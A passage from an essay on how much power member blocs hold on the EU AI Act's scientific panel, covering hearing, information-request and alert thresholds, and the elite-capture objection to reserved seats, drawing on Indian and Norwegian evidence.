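- **Hearings:** if three members ask, the Chair may have the panel's secretariat organise a hearing with outside groups.
- **Information:** a member in charge of a task (a rapporteur) can ask for information from the company behind a general-purpose model, with the support of a third of the panel.
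- **Alerts:** a majority of the members can formally alert the AI Office to a risk from such a model.

With 60 members, a third is 20 and a majority is 31. The table shows how much outside support a united group would need.

| Seats held by the group | To ask for a hearing | To request information | To issue an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 more members | 19 more | 30 more |
| 3 | None | 17 more | 28 more |
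| 20 | None | None, if the rapporteur agrees | 11 more |

One member can start preparing an alert or volunteer for tasks. Three members can ask for a hearing, but the Chair doesn't have to agree. Seven countries have three nationals on the panel, so each of these groups could make the request without help, while the only Maltese member would need the support of two members from other countries. A hearing may be the most useful power for a marginalised community, because it can bring in people who could never meet the requirements for a seat. The conclusions must also be public.

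Twenty members are enough to support a request for information, but not to start one. The Commission appoints the rapporteur in consultation with the Chair, and only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task can see what the company provides. A group of 20 with no one in those roles would need someone else to make the request and wouldn't see the answer. As in the Indian councils, one member in a key role may have more influence than several ordinary members.

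The AI Office also makes the final decision. It can refuse a request for information as unnecessary or disproportionate, and it can close an alert without taking measures. It has two weeks to deal with a complete submission in either case.

Dividing seats in proportion to votes doesn't give blocs proportional power. If the earlier blocs of 64, 24 and 12 voters elected a panel of 60 by proportional approval voting, they would get 39, 14 and seven seats. The largest bloc could issue alerts by itself. Neither of the other blocs would have enough seats to support a request for information by itself, but their 21 members together would.

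But a united group can have more influence than the table suggests if the other members are divided. If each of the others tossed a coin to decide whether to support an alert, one member's vote would change the result about 10% of the time, three votes cast together about 31%, and 20 votes more than 99%. Real experts don't vote at random, and if most of them agree, a small group's votes will rarely matter. Absences make an alert harder to issue, because it needs a majority of all members, not just those who vote.

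The panel could eventually provide the missing evidence about AI boards. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions, except for some confidential material, and the participants and conclusions of its hearings. A researcher could check whether hearings on discrimination, for example, came from members with a particular background. But the required publications don't include votes or unsuccessful requests, so outsiders might not know that a request had failed with 19 supporters.

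### Who gets the reserved seat?

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò doubts that any influence a group gains through its seat will help most of its members. In *Elite Capture* (2022), he argues that the best-placed people in a group tend to take control of things meant for the whole group. Members who reach important decision-making bodies have usually had advantages, such as education and contacts, that others in the group lack. If colleagues defer to such a person as the group's voice, they may hear very little about the members who are worst off.

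Expert panels seem especially open to this objection because their entry requirements favour people who have already done well. The Norwegian evidence also fits the objection, since the women who joined the boards gained while other women in the same companies did not.

The Indian evidence is more mixed. The quota in West Bengal brought in women who were less privileged than the usual council heads. Of the women in reserved posts, 46% were officially below the poverty line, compared with 28% of other heads, and they had nearly three fewer years of schooling. But 80% of them could read, compared with about 35% of women in these villages in the 1991 census. Some may also have spoken for someone else, since 43% said their husbands helped them with the job and 17% were married to a current or former council member.

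One reply to Táíwò is that the seat would otherwise go to someone even further from the group. A professor who grew up in a poor community may have left it long ago, but most of the others on the panel never lived in one. Another reply is that some experiences stay with people after they succeed. The women heads were better educated than most village women, yet they still invested more in drinking water. This second reply is weaker for a group whose richer and poorer members want different things. A disabled lawyer and a disabled person who depends on benefits may both want accessible software, but only the person on benefits is likely to have an automated system stop their income.

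A board could respond by reserving a minimum number of seats for people on low incomes or without a degree, or by paying members enough that they could afford to serve. But each extra condition shrinks the pool of candidates, and someone who meets all of them may have the least time for meetings.

Táíwò proposes focusing less on who is in the room and more on what people outside it can get done. His example is Flint, Michigan, where residents whose tap water contained lead worked with scientists to test it, and used the results to force officials to act. For AI, this might mean giving communities money to hire their own experts and test the systems that make decisions about them. Any member of the EU panel, whatever their background, could then bring the communities' findings to a hearing.
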